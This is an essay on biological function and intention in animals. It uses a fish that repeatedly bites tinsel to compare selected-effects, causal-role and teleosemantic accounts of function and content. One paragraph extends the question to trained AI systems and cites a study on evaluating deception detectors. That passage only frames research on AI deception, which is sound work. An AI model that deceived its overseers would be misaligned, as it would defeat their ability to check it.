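# Biological Function and Intention in Animals and Artificial Agents: The Fish That Keeps Biting the Tinsel

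## The fish, the tinsel and the ways to describe what it is doing

Biologists and philosophers explain what an animal does by its biological function or by the animal's intention, and the two are easy to confuse. A biological function is the effect of a trait or behaviour that explains why natural selection kept it. An intention is an agent's own commitment to bringing something about. Much behaviour has a function that nobody intends. When sand blows at a person's face, she blinks, and the blink keeps the sand out whether or not she meant to blink. It is often hard to tell whether an animal's behaviour only has a function or whether the animal also has a goal of its own.

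A fish that feeds on small silvery prey sees someone trail a strip of tinsel through the water. It bites the tinsel, gets nothing to eat, and a little later bites again, and it keeps doing this. This fish is invented, but real fish like it are not rare. In a letter to Science News, Marvin Kahn recalled wanting to show a colleague how arbitrary the rules of lure design were. He made a lure in about five minutes from pencil eraser and correction fluid, and caught two chain pickerel with it that evening. An old memory of two fish is weak evidence, but it perhaps shows that a lure need not look much like a meal to a human eye.

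### Four descriptions of one strike

On the misfire description, a mechanism built to catch prey has responded to the wrong object. Striking at small, bright, moving things put food in the mouths of the fish's ancestors, and the tinsel has triggered the same mechanism. On the mistaken-meal description, the fish wants food and takes the tinsel for food. On the biting description, the fish wants to bite bright moving things and has just succeeded. On the bare-response description, the fish wants nothing. A glint crosses its eye and its jaws close, roughly as a knee jerks when a doctor taps it.

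A ten-minute film of the fish would show a turn, a lunge, a closed mouth, a pause and another lunge, and all four descriptions would fit every frame. Ruth Garrett Millikan's *Varieties of Purposive Behavior* (2021) makes a related point about movement in general. A mouse called Amos is running across her kitchen floor away from a cat, and in the same motion he runs towards a waiting broom, the kitchen clock and London. Millikan picks the right description by asking which of these effects helped Amos's ancestors to survive, and that was getting away from predators, not getting nearer to large cities. The same question favours "striking at prey" over "swimming north" for the fish. But it only chooses among descriptions of the behaviour, and Millikan leaves open what, if anything, is in the mouse's mind. So the misfire description does not really compete with the other three, because it could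 be true of a fish that wants food, wants to bite or wants nothing.

Sometimes the misfire description is nearly all we need. Tentacled snakes hunt by exploiting the C-start, an escape response in which a fish bends its body and darts away from a disturbance. *Evolution of Brains and Behavior for Optimal Foraging* (Catania, 2013) describes how the snakes startle fish towards their own strike. *Snakes trick prey for easy meal*, in The Scientist, reports the details of Catania's experiment. The snake lies with its neck in a J, head turned back towards its body, and shakes its side when a fish swims into position. In 78% of cases the fish fled from the snake's body towards its head. The snakes caught 65% of the fish that turned towards them and half of those that turned away. Nobody would say that the fish were trying to get eaten. It is also hard to say that they wanted to escape and misjudged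 the direction, because the whole response takes less than a tenth of a second, which leaves little time for judgement.

Observers are much more inclined to talk about minds in the tinsel case, and in a similar case involving a real fish. The male swordtail characin, from Trinidad and Venezuela, has a small bean-shaped patch on a thread attached to his gill flap, which he flares in front of a female. She bites it, and he mates with her while she is busy. Yong (2012), in *Male characins fish for females with ant-shaped body parts*, writes that the female "clearly thinks that the flag is food", citing how vigorously she bites it. But a vigorous bite is just as good evidence for the biting description, and it is compatible with the bare response too. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) warns about this habit. It concludes that animats, simulated creatures that evolved inside a computer, look like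 agents with intentions for reasons that lie in the human observer. The paper also holds that real goals require an integrated structure of causes and effects inside the system. That is a strong claim, but the warning does not depend on it.

What separates the descriptions is what each leads one to expect when something changes.

| Description | Has anything gone wrong? | What should alter the next strike |
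|---|---|---|
| Misfire | Yes: the mechanism has failed to do what selection kept it for | Making the tinsel less like the prey that the fish's ancestors caught |
| Mistaken meal | Yes: the fish has made a mistake | Feeding the fish, or letting it find out that tinsel is not food |
| Biting | No | Offering something better to bite; whether food follows should not matter |
| Bare response | No, as far as the fish's wants go, since it has none | Changing the glint itself: its size, speed or brightness |

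These expectations are harder to tell apart in a real tank. A well-fed fish might ignore the tinsel because it doesn't want food, which would support the mistaken-meal description. But a full stomach might also raise the threshold of a response, so that only a brighter glint triggers a bite, and this explanation doesn't require the fish to want anything. Many responses also fade when a harmless stimulus is repeated, so a fish that gradually stops striking may not have discovered anything about tinsel.

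Scientific American's *For Unendowed Fish, A Fake Dinner Leads to Sex* reports that researchers fed one group of female characins a diet full of ants and another group other food. After ten days the females met two males, one with an ant-like ornament from a community that eats ants, and one from an area where ants are a small part of the diet. The ant-fed females were much more likely to go for the ant-like ornament. So recent meals change what a female bites, which counts against any version of the bare response that is fixed at birth. But the ant-fed females would behave this way whether they had come to expect ants or feeding had merely retuned their response.

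A definition from computer science distinguishes more sharply between describing the fish as mistaking tinsel for a meal and describing it as trying to bite. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent once it, too, was guaranteed to produce that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. She would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intended the growth. For the fish, the other action is staying still. If food drifted into its mouth whenever it did so, a fish that was after food would have no reason to chase tinsel, but a fish that was after biting would have as much reason as before.

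Ward and colleagues show, however, that intentions inferred from behaviour match the agent's own reasons only if the agent is assumed to be robustly optimal, which roughly means that it keeps choosing well when its circumstances change. A fish that merely responds to tinsel would keep lunging at it even with free food alongside, and so would look just like a fish that loves to bite. To tell the two apart, one would have to change the task, for example by putting the tinsel behind a pane of glass with a way round it, and see whether the fish looks for that way round.

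The contrast between responding and wanting can also be overstated. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) distinguishes mechanistic descriptions, which explain behaviour by a system's internal state, from descriptions that combine goals or other norms with beliefs. A fish that wants food still has nerves and muscles, so its strike would have a complete mechanistic description too. The two descriptions compete when we say that the fish "merely responds", because "merely" rules out wanting.

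The fish's mistake can be described in several ways. It may take the tinsel for food, for a small fish, or for something good to swallow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* sets out a well-known argument by the philosopher Donald Davidson about this kind of ambiguity. If a dog, Fido, believes that the cat is in the tree, one could just as well say he believes that the small furry object is in the tallest object in the yard. Davidson thought that, without speech, no behaviour would justify choosing one description over the other. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, finds such arguments weak. He thinks that, with good data on what dogs can and cannot tell apart, human language could specify what a dog believes, though in a long-winded way. Allen seems right that the matter is open to experiment. One could narrow the choices by offering the fish something silvery and inedible,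 then something brown and nourishing, though it is less certain that only one description would ever remain.

### Function, goal, representation, content, intention

The descriptions rely on a few terms, and much of the confusion about the fish comes from using one term where another is meant.

The heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping blood kept ancestors with hearts alive. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise didn't help those ancestors survive, so it isn't part of the function. A heart that stops still has its function but is failing to perform it. Philosophers dispute the details, but this account is enough to make sense of "misfire".

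Goal-directed behaviour, whether or not it is intended, keeps reaching the same outcome by different means as circumstances change. A thermostat is a minimal example. It keeps a room at twenty degrees by running the boiler for hours on a cold morning and hardly at all when the sun is out, yet no one credits it with an intention.

A representation is an inner state that stands for some condition of the world and can be wrong about it. A map is a familiar external analogue. If a flood carries away a bridge, an old map still represents a bridge there, although it is now wrong.

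Content is what a representation presents as being the case, or what it directs a system to do. A map's content might be that a bridge crosses the river at a particular bend, and the paper carries that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a belief that today is sunny. Whether the belief is true depends on both the weather and the belief's content, since a belief that today is hot might be false on the same day. It is hard to say what determines the content of a state in a fish's brain, and there are several rival answers. The mistaken-meal description requires an answer on which something in the fish presents the tinsel as food, because otherwise the fish is not mistaken.

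An intention is an agent's commitment to bringing about an end, under a description that the agent's own states supply. Someone who goes out to buy milk and finds the shop shut will try the next one, because she set out to get milk. One movement can fit several descriptions, and the agent may intend it under only some of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells Davidson's example of a man who, with one movement of his hand, flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar, but does not alert the burglar intentionally.

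Wanting something is not enough for intending to get it. A person can want clean teeth, know that a dentist could clean them, and never go. The mistaken-meal and biting descriptions both attribute a want to the fish, but not yet an intention. The word "intentional" can also confuse, because philosophers use it for any state that is about something. Allen explains that a thought about Provence is intentional in this sense even if the thinker has no plans to travel. Ordinary intentions are also about things, including things that do not exist. A person can intend to catch a unicorn, so the absence of prey does not rule out that the fish intends to catch some.

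### Why it matters that the fish keeps biting

Any hungry animal can strike at tinsel once by mistake, but one that wants food and can learn has had plenty of chances to stop by the fiftieth strike.

Several different failings could make the fish seem unable to learn. It may be unable to see any difference between tinsel and prey. It may see the difference but not remember how the last strike ended, or it may remember and strike anyway because the memory doesn't affect its behavior. A general inability to learn would count against crediting the fish with much of a mind. But if the same fish soon learned to avoid a lure that pricked it, that would rule out a general inability, and its repeated strikes at tinsel would need another explanation.

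Or perhaps there is real prey among the tinsel, and striking at glints sometimes catches it. A strike uses little energy. Suppose a catch brings in fifty times the energy that a strike uses up. Then striking is worthwhile on average as long as more than one glint in fifty is a fish, and an animal that gave up after a dozen empty mouthfuls would do worse than one that carried on. Hart, Webster and Ward call the selection pressure on foraging in fish intense, so giving up too early could be a serious disadvantage. *Pushme pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) makes the general point with the blink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. Those few successes are enough to account for its spread. Frequent failure is therefore not evidence that a behaviour lacks a function. Nor is it evidence of stupidity if the fish cannot tell the tinsel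 from the prey around it. If it can, and it keeps going back to the same useless strip, the chance that any given glint is prey no longer justifies the strikes.

The remaining possibility is that the fish's goal is to bite tinsel. People have similar goals. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay on evolution and motive, points out that a scoop of ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt in it than anything our ancestors came across. A taste for sweetness presumably spread because sweet things fed those who ate them, but someone who buys a second scoop wants the ice cream itself and has not mistaken it for scarce nourishment. Selection can make a creature want the sign of a benefit, such as sweetness or a silvery flash, as well as the benefit itself, and the creature can then satisfy one want without the other. Counting strikes will not settle whether a fish has anything that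 deserves to be called a want. If food never came again, a fish that had kept biting because of occasional rewards might eventually slow down, but a fish whose goal was to bite would carry on, and so would one that could not learn. Experiments on learning can provide better evidence, because researchers change what an outcome is worth to the animal and then watch whether its behaviour changes.

Trained machines raise the same question. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a program to lower its score for errors, which engineers call the loss. This history explains much of a trained system's behaviour, as the fish's history does for the fish, but it doesn't settle what the system is pursuing, if anything. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers the suggestion that a model's goal is to reduce its training loss, and compares it with saying that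 every animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness, something animals hardly think about. The paper also allows that several attributions of belief may predict the same behaviour in every situation anyone cares about, and that there may be no fact as to which is right. Unlike the fish, a machine also has makers, and what they wanted from it can differ both from what the training rewarded and from what the system goes on to pursue.

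## Biological function: what the strike was selected to do

Calling the strike at tinsel a misfire implies that striking is for something. That implication relies on the selected-effects account, which defines a trait's function as the effect for which selection kept it. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) criticize this account in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, but they call it the most widely accepted of the theories that trace functions to causal history.

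### How an effect becomes a function

Suppose some of the fish's ancestors readily struck at small, bright, moving things and others rarely did. The strikes stirred up the water, used energy, perhaps revealed the fish to herons, and occasionally caught prey. Fish that caught more prey left more offspring, which inherited the readiness to strike. After enough generations, nearly all the fish struck at glints, partly because earlier strikes had caught prey. On the selected-effects account, this makes catching prey the function of the strike.

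Each step is needed. If all the ancestors had struck equally readily, selection could not have favored the readier ones. If the young had not inherited the readiness, their parents' success in catching prey would not have made the next generation readier to strike. The effect must also have helped the ancestors survive or reproduce. Every strike that caught prey also stirred the water, but the stirring did not help the fish. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Elliott Sober for such cases: evolution selected strikes that stir the water, but it selected *for* catching prey.

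Earlier meals explain later strikes, even though each meal comes after the strike that caught it. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, illustrates this kind of explanation with zebra stripes, which on the leading theory deter biting flies. Zebras have stripes now because stripes deterred flies in the past, and striped zebras therefore outbred plain ones. Garson thinks this explains why zebras in general have stripes, but doubts that it explains why any one zebra has them, which may depend wholly on its parents' genes and its own development.

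The account took shape in the 1970s and 1980s, and its best-known proponents disagreed about what they were doing. Larry Wright proposed that an organ is there because it does what it does. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, treats this as a precursor of the selected-effects account. But Wright refused to read "because it does this" as short for "because things like it did this in the past", and Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, complains that he never explains how something being true now can cause something else to be true now. She denies that his analysis overlaps with hers, in which the "because" is historical.

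Karen Neander reached a similar view by asking what biologists mean by "function". According to Amundson and Lauder's *Function without purpose*, she was analysing the language of specialists, who implicitly take a trait's function to be the effect that natural selection selected it for. Millikan instead offers a theoretical definition of what functions are, like "water is H2O", regardless of what people have in mind when they talk about them.

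The difference matters for one objection to these accounts. Wright and several others objected that "function" could hardly mean an effect of selection, because William Harvey identified the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection. This is a good objection to a claim about what everybody means by the word. It doesn't apply to Millikan's account, because people can recognise a function without knowing what makes it one, just as they recognised water long before they knew about hydrogen. It also doesn't apply to Neander's account if she is describing only how modern biologists use the word.

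### Proper functions and Normal conditions

Millikan uses the term "proper function", where "proper" means a thing's own, as in "property". Roughly, a thing has a proper function if it copies features of earlier things, those features helped produce a certain effect, and the thing exists because the earlier things had that effect. Hearts and inborn strikes have proper functions of this kind. A thing can also derive a proper function from whatever produced it. Millikan (2021), in *Explanation in Biopsychology*, gives the example of a duckling imprinting on its mother. The imprinting mechanism has a long history of helping ducklings follow their mothers. The memory it forms in this duckling has the function of helping it recognise one particular duck, and perhaps nothing before had exactly that function.

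Because the definition depends on past selection, a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood. Likewise, if a fish sees so poorly that its lunges always fall short, its strike still has the function of catching prey, because the fish inherited the strike from ancestors that caught prey with it.

Sometimes a sound organ fails to do its job because the surroundings are wrong. Millikan writes "Normal", with a capital, to mark an ideal that comes from history. Normal conditions are roughly those in which the ancestors' behaviour actually helped them to survive and breed. She argues that they can't be the average conditions for mice, because then throwing every mouse except Amos into outer space would make outer space Normal for mice. They also can't be the best conditions for a mouse, because those would include no cats, and then there would be nothing to run away from.

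Normal conditions for the strike include water clear enough to see through and, most importantly, a glint that comes from something edible. When the fish bites tinsel, only the edible source is missing. The fish's eyes, nerves and jaws may be working exactly as they did when its ancestors caught food, so "misfire" is misleading if it is taken to mean that something is wrong with the fish.

Normal conditions can also be rare. A sperm's tail has the function of getting it to an ovum, but hardly any sperm arrive. Millikan mentions a rumour that human babies can go into instant hibernation when they fall into very cold water. If this is true, and the ability saved enough babies to fix the genes for it, then it has a function that almost no baby ever needs. What happens most often is also not necessarily Normal. Millikan points out that a small fish usually gets eaten by a bigger one, but this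 is not Normal for the small fish.

### What a strike is worth

An invented example shows what happens to the strike's function when striking no longer benefits the fish. In the example, 10% of the flashes the fish sees come from prey. A catch raises the fish's prospects of leaving offspring by 10 units, and an empty strike lowers them by 0.5. The average gain from a strike is therefore 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 units. More generally, if *p* is the chance that a flash comes from prey, striking benefits the fish on average when 10*p* > 0.5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 0.5/10.5, about 5%.

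Now anglers arrive, and a hook replaces one of the empty flashes in every hundred. A fish that takes a hook loses 100 units.

| In every hundred flashes | Before the hooks | After the hooks |
|---|---|---|
| Prey | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Empty | 90 × −0.5 = −45 | 89 × −0.5 = −44.5 |
| Hooks | none | 1 × −100 = −100 |
| Average for each strike | 0.55 | −0.445 |

The prey is as plentiful as ever, but the average strike now harms the fish. With these figures, one hook in about 180 flashes would cancel the gain.

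The function of the strike is still to catch prey. The fish inherited it from ancestors that multiplied because it caught them food, and anglers can't change that history. Measuring whether the strike benefits the fish today therefore can't show what it is for.

The strike could eventually lose its function, though. As Garson states the selected-effects account, a trait's function is what selection *recently* favoured it for. If the hooks stayed for thousands of generations, fish that seldom struck would outbreed the eager ones, and selection would no longer maintain the indiscriminate strike. Any fish that still had it would have a remnant of earlier selection. It is unclear how recent the selection has to be, and the arithmetic doesn't determine in which generation the function would lapse.

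### Catching prey or biting glints?

Every ancestor that caught prey this way did so by striking at a glint, and the fish strikes at glints far more reliably than it catches prey. It may therefore seem arbitrary to say that selection favoured catching prey rather than striking at glints. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, addresses this problem with the example of a fly, using work by the biologists Collett and Land.

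A male hoverfly spends much of the day hovering on one spot, ready to dart after any female that passes. He also darts after pebbles, midges and distant birds. He flies in a straight line to where the target is going to be, instead of turning towards where it is. He can do this because females are all about the same size, so he first sees them at about 0.7 metres, and they cruise at about 8 metres per second. His own acceleration is steady, at 30 to 35 metres per second squared. With these values fixed, the correct turn depends only on where the image falls on his retina and how fast it moves. He takes the angle of the image, subtracts a tenth of its angular velocity, and adds or subtracts 180 degrees. An image at 60 degrees, moving at 100 degrees per second, gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so he turns through 130 degrees.

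Millikan compares three rules that might describe him. The proximal rule is the turning formula. The distal rule is "If you see a female, catch it". The overkill rule, as she calls it, is to dart after anything that takes up about half a degree on his retina. The male conforms to the overkill rule very reliably and to the distal rule only now and then. Yet she holds that the distal rule is one of his biological purposes and the overkill rule is not. Males gained nothing by chasing pebbles. They became ancestors when the thing they chased was a female, and they caught her by following the formula, so the formula is also among their purposes.

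Fitting past successes isn't enough either. Suppose no female's image had ever crossed a male's retina at between 500 and 510 degrees per second in a certain direction. Then a rule to stay put in those cases and use the formula in all others would fit every successful chase. Millikan rejects this rule because the exception doesn't help explain the successes. In her analogy, a coat keeps its wearer warm because it has a fur lining, and its being red adds nothing to that explanation.

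"Bite whatever glints" is the fish's overkill rule. In the invented example, its ancestors lost half a unit on each empty strike, and only the catches made up for those losses, so the catches explain why the strike spread. Millikan thinks that most traits have a series of functions, each helping to bring about the next, and that no single one is ever *the* function. The strike closes the jaws on a moving object, which puts prey in the mouth, which feeds the fish. A fish that bites tinsel has performed the first of these functions but not the others. Similarly, a male hoverfly that chases a bird has turned correctly, even if the bird then notices and eats him. So the biting description is partly right to count the fish as having just succeeded, even before we consider what the fish wants. Whether the same history also determines what a state in the fish's brain is about is a separate question.

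In Millikan's view, function even determines what counts as behaviour. She excludes the knee jerk, though it follows a very reliable law, because as far as anyone knows it never helped anybody survive. She excludes the sounds of choking for the same reason. By her test, the bare-response description's comparison of the strike to a knee jerk is poor, because the strike has a function.

### Accounts that need fewer ancestors

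Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of a larger system. On this causal-role account, pumping is the heart's function because it helps to explain how blood gets round the body, and the heart's evolutionary history is irrelevant. But a part's function then depends on which capacity one wants to explain. The strike contributes to the fish's capacity to feed itself by catching prey, and to a village's capacity to land fish by driving in the hook. On Cummins's account, these are equally good functions.

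Such functions do not allow for malfunction. Clouds have the function of producing rain in a system that keeps the soil moist, but a cloud that drifts away without raining has not malfunctioned. On Millikan's reading, Cummins requires that anything that functions as a pump be able to pump. A heart too diseased to pump would therefore have lost its function, whereas a doctor would want to say that it was failing to perform it.

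An outsider must also decide what belongs in the system. A washing machine may clean clothes if someone pours in hot water from a bucket, and Millikan observes that nothing in the machine determines whether this counts as proper input. Similarly, nothing in the fish's present state marks tinsel as improper input. An analyst could rule tinsel out and then call the strike an error, but he would probably have got the rule from the fish's history.

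Cummins objected that the effects of a trait don't explain why an organism has it, because its genes do. Millikan answers that nothing has just one cause, and that a trait which kept an ancestor alive helped cause a descendant with that trait to exist. Garson's restriction to whole populations allows a more cautious answer, because even if Cummins is right about why an individual fish has the trait, past meals can still explain why striking is common.

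Allen and Bekoff (1994), a philosopher and an ethologist, conclude that both accounts of function have a role in biology, and Millikan also finds both useful. Explaining how the eye and jaw together produce a lunge requires functions of Cummins's kind. But a description of what the parts can do does not provide a standard for saying that the lunge at tinsel has failed.

Organisational accounts base function on how a trait helps to maintain itself, rather than on ancestry. As Garson summarises them, a trait has a function if its past effects help to keep the trait itself in existence, whether or not selection was involved. The strike feeds the fish and so keeps it alive to strike again. This gives the strike a function in this one fish, wherever the fish came from. It is less clear what to say about a young fish that has met only tinsel. Its strikes have never fed it, so they have not yet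 helped to maintain its ability to strike, but we would still like to say that they have failed. A defender could appeal to the strikes that feed other fish of its kind, but then the function would depend on the fish's relatives, if not its ancestors.

Garson's generalised selected-effects account requires selection but not reproduction. It defines a trait's function as the activity that made the trait out-reproduce or outlast its rivals within a population. Selection within a single lifetime can therefore give a trait a function. For example, an infant that tries out various cries may find that a piercing one brings its father. Once that cry has displaced the others, the cry's function is to bring him.

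Garson's main example is the connections between nerve cells. If a newborn kitten has a patch over one eye, within a few months most of the cells in its visual cortex respond only to the other eye. Disuse alone can't be the reason, because a kitten deprived of sight in both eyes keeps cells that respond to both. The connections from the working eye must have displaced those from the covered eye. Connections don't have offspring, but he argues that the surviving connections have acquired the function of doing whatever let them survive.

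If a keeper drops a pellet into the tank whenever the fish bites the tinsel, and the fish bites it more often as a result, then on Garson's account the bite soon has the function of producing pellets. The same bite can therefore fail to catch prey and still succeed in producing a pellet. Fagerberg has objected that the theory allows functions to conflict. The brain's reward system, for instance, might have the evolved function of making us seek food and sex, and a learned function of making us seek cocaine at their expense. Garson welcomes this as a discovery about such traits. He adds that the traditional theory also allows conflicts, because selection between groups can oppose what selection between individuals favours.

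Derived functions may make Garson's extension unnecessary. A rat that falls ill after eating soap will refuse soap from then on. Millikan holds that avoiding soap is now one of the rat's biological purposes, even if no rat ever avoided soap before, and even if an infection caused the illness and the soap was harmless. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that people who think the traditional theory cannot give functions to traits that first appear during an individual's lifetime have usually misunderstood derived functions. Garson accepts derived functions, but finds it convoluted to explain new traits through them, and sees no principled reason to reserve direct functions for things that get copied.

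On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones last, yet nobody thinks that hardness is *for* withstanding the sea, or that a rock that erodes has malfunctioned. Garson first replied to this case that the rocks are not a population, because how fast one erodes makes no difference to the others. Critics then raised the case of rocks that grind each other down, in a rockfall or a rock tumbler. *Functions and Populations* concedes that requiring more interaction among the rocks won't exclude these cases, and that one critic, Schulte, has made a substantive revision necessary. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* adds the case of organisms that would gain functions merely by competing with another species. Garson tries to block this by requiring members of a population to be of the same type, but the paper argues that this requirement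 fails.

The traditional theory is hardly less vulnerable to counterexamples, since clay crystals may undergo a kind of natural selection that includes copying, yet no biologist says they have functions. The two versions give the same result for an inborn strike, but different results for learned behaviour and perhaps for trained networks, which do not reproduce.

### A fish with no ancestors

The selected-effects account implies that two physically identical fish can differ in whether their organs have functions, which many people find hard to accept. If randomly drifting molecules happened to form an exact copy of the fish, the copy would swim off and strike at the tinsel, and its heart would pump blood. But the copy would have no ancestors, so on Millikan's account its heart would not be for pumping and its strike would not be for catching prey. Philosophers call the human version of this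 case Swampman, after Davidson's story of a double that lightning creates in a swamp. On the causal-role account, the copy's organs would have the same functions as the original's, because only what the parts can do now matters.

Millikan accepts the consequence. The copy has all the marks by which people recognise purpose, just as fool's gold looks like gold even to people who know what "gold" means. In practice the marks are excellent evidence, because nothing nearly so complex has ever turned up without the right history. But they are only signs of purpose, as red litmus paper is only a sign of acid. If her definition is a theoretical one, an imaginary counterexample does little to undermine it. Garson makes the consequence easier to accept by comparing having a function to being a sibling. Both depend on history, so an exact duplicate of a woman's brother would not be her brother.

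She also uses the case against her opponents. In her view, no part of the double could be defective, because no part is supposed to do anything. Suppose that the copied fish has a leaking heart valve. Someone who looks only at present capacities can report that blood flows backwards, but needs a further reason to call this a defect and not simply the way this creature works. Comparing it with ordinary fish won't help, since it is not one of them. This is a strong argument for bringing in history, but it also exposes the least attractive part of Millikan's position, which is that the leak would not count as a defect even though it could kill the copy just as it would an ordinary fish. A defender of the organisational account can say that the leak is a defect because it threatens the loop by which the copy keeps itself alive.

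How soon the copy acquired functions would depend on the account. On an organisational account, its first real meal would probably be enough. On Garson's, it would have to learn something by trial and error. On the traditional account, its strike would have no function until the copy had descendants and selection favoured some of them over others.

Whether or not the copy's organs have functions, it would lunge at the tinsel at the same moment and with the same force as the original. So the strike's function can't be part of what triggers it. Millikan agrees, and calls the fact that a thing has a function "causally impotent". The ancestors' catches explain why fish with such eyes, nerves and jaws exist, but a particular lunge depends on the state of those parts at the time.

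## What the fish's brain state represents, and whether it is mistaken

Suppose a group of cells in the fish's brain becomes active whenever a small, bright, moving thing crosses its view, and this activity, the strike signal, makes the fish strike. A real brain is surely more complicated. If the strike signal represents food, it is false when only tinsel is there, but if it represents a small, bright, moving thing, it is true. It might instead be just a command to strike, which is neither true nor false, or it might have no definite content.

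### Why correlation is not enough

The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the crude causal theory and illustrates its main fault with Joan, who glimpses a small fox and believes she has seen a cat. Because a fox can cause this type of state, the theory implies that the state means "a cat or a small fox", so Joan is right after all. By the same reasoning, the cause of any apparent error becomes part of what the state represents, so the error disappears. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. In the fish's case, the strike signal would mean "prey or tinsel", then "prey, tinsel or a wet leaf catching the sun", and the fish could never be wrong.

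A theory could say that the signal represents only what causes it in good conditions. But if good conditions are just those in which the fish gets things right, the theory assumes what it was supposed to explain. Appealing to biological function can avoid this circularity, because we can say when a mechanism did what natural selection kept it for without mentioning what any state means. Theories of content that use function this way are called teleosemantic.

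In Fred Dretske's version, a state indicates a condition only if, given the state and the usual background, the condition is certain to hold. Indication therefore can't be wrong, but a state can have the *function* of indicating something and fail to do it. Dretske tested the idea on ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets direct the bacteria towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment that is nearly free of oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. This is a mistake only if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have performed it correctly.

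As a remedy, Dretske proposed that a creature's state definitely represents a distant thing only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect it, so that no fixed list of nearer signs could be what the state represents instead. A fish with one inborn response to glints would not qualify, but it might if it could also learn to find prey by smell, by ripples and by the behaviour of other fish. As the encyclopedia points out, though, this requirement seems to rule out error in any inborn sensory system, and Dretske himself later appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement. His strict notion of indication is also hard to apply to the fish. When only 10% of flashes come from prey, as in the earlier example, it is doubtful that the strike signal ever indicated prey at all.

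### What the strike needs

Millikan's theory of representation starts from how an animal uses a signal. One mechanism, the producer, makes the representation, and another, the consumer, uses it to guide behaviour. Selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. When a beaver senses danger, for example, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, and otherwise wasted energy, so the splash means that there is danger at the place and time of the splash. A splash somewhere else an hour later would mean danger at that place and time. This systematic match between signals and conditions is part of what makes the splash a representation.

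In the fish, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is whatever directs the lunge. The lunge fed the fish's ancestors when something edible was in front of them, so the strike signal means roughly "food there, now", which is false when the target is tinsel.

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, puts a similar view into a formula. A consumer whose biological purpose is to achieve an end *E* responds to a representation *R* with behaviour *B*. *R* then represents the condition *C* that ensures that *B* achieves *E*. For the fish, *R* is the strike signal, *B* the lunge and *E* the catching of prey, so *C* is prey in the direction of the lunge. What the signal represents doesn't depend on what usually sets it off. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and look up when they hear the eagle call. Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that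 clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the eagle calls. The call would still mean "eagle", because looking up can save a monkey's life only when there is an eagle to see.

On this view, if nine in ten flashes don't come from prey, nine in ten strike signals are false. This error rate is not an objection to the view, because a strike can also fail most of the time and still have the function of catching prey.

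To succeed, the strike needed oxygen in the water and ordinary gravity as well as food, so one might worry that the signal represents these too. Defenders of Millikan reply that only conditions specific to the signal count, and the water contains oxygen whether or not the signal occurs. A fly that carries a disease is a harder case. Catching it does a frog no good, so perhaps the frog's signal means "food that is not infected". By the same reasoning, the strike signal would mean "food with no hook in it". Millikan answers that the producer would then need the function of making signals that match so specific a condition. It could have that function only if something reaching the animal's eyes carried information about infection or hooks, and nothing does. A silvery flash is some evidence of food, but a minnow on a hook may look just like a free one. This reply seems reasonable, but it brings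 the producer back into a theory that had seemed to rely on the consumer, and the encyclopedia leaves open whether Millikan has changed her view or only explained it.

The strike has a series of functions, from closing the jaws to feeding the fish, so the signal could also be taken to mean "stomach filler" or "something that will help me reproduce". Papineau answers that what the signal represents depends on the specific function of the component it guides, which is the most immediate effect that component is supposed to have within the larger system. If the fish catches a minnow but fails to digest it, the fault lies in the stomach, not the prey-catching system. So the signal that guides the prey-catching system represents prey. In the frog's case, Millikan prefers "food" and Papineau "flying insect". The difference between food and prey doesn't matter for tinsel, which is neither, but it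 might for a nourishing pellet, which is food but not prey.

### What the eye responds to

Karen Neander reaches the opposite conclusion about the tinsel. On her theory, a sensory state represents what the system producing it has the function of responding to, where responding to something means being caused by it to do something else. A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things. It cannot respond to nutritional value, because whether a speck is nourishing makes no difference to the light that reaches the eye, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestral frog had. So the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving thing there". By the same argument, the fish's strike signal means "small, bright, moving thing there", which is true of the tinsel.

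The visual system also responds to light on the retina, which is a more immediate cause of the signal than the object is, so Neander has to explain why the signal doesn't represent the light. She argues that selection favoured responding to the light because this was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Critics dispute whether she can justify adding this condition, and whether it gives the right results for other senses, such as smell.

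Neander's theory still allows for error. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Similarly, the fish's strike signal would be false if it occurred when a large shape loomed over the fish. But on her theory, a healthy fish that bites tinsel in good light has made no visual mistake. Papineau traces this result to an assumption that a trait in a healthy animal can't fail merely because its surroundings are unhelpful. If Neander does assume this, the complaint is fair, because a strike can fail merely because there is no prey. But Papineau is criticizing a 1995 paper, and the complaint doesn't address Neander's argument that the eye is insensitive to nutrition.

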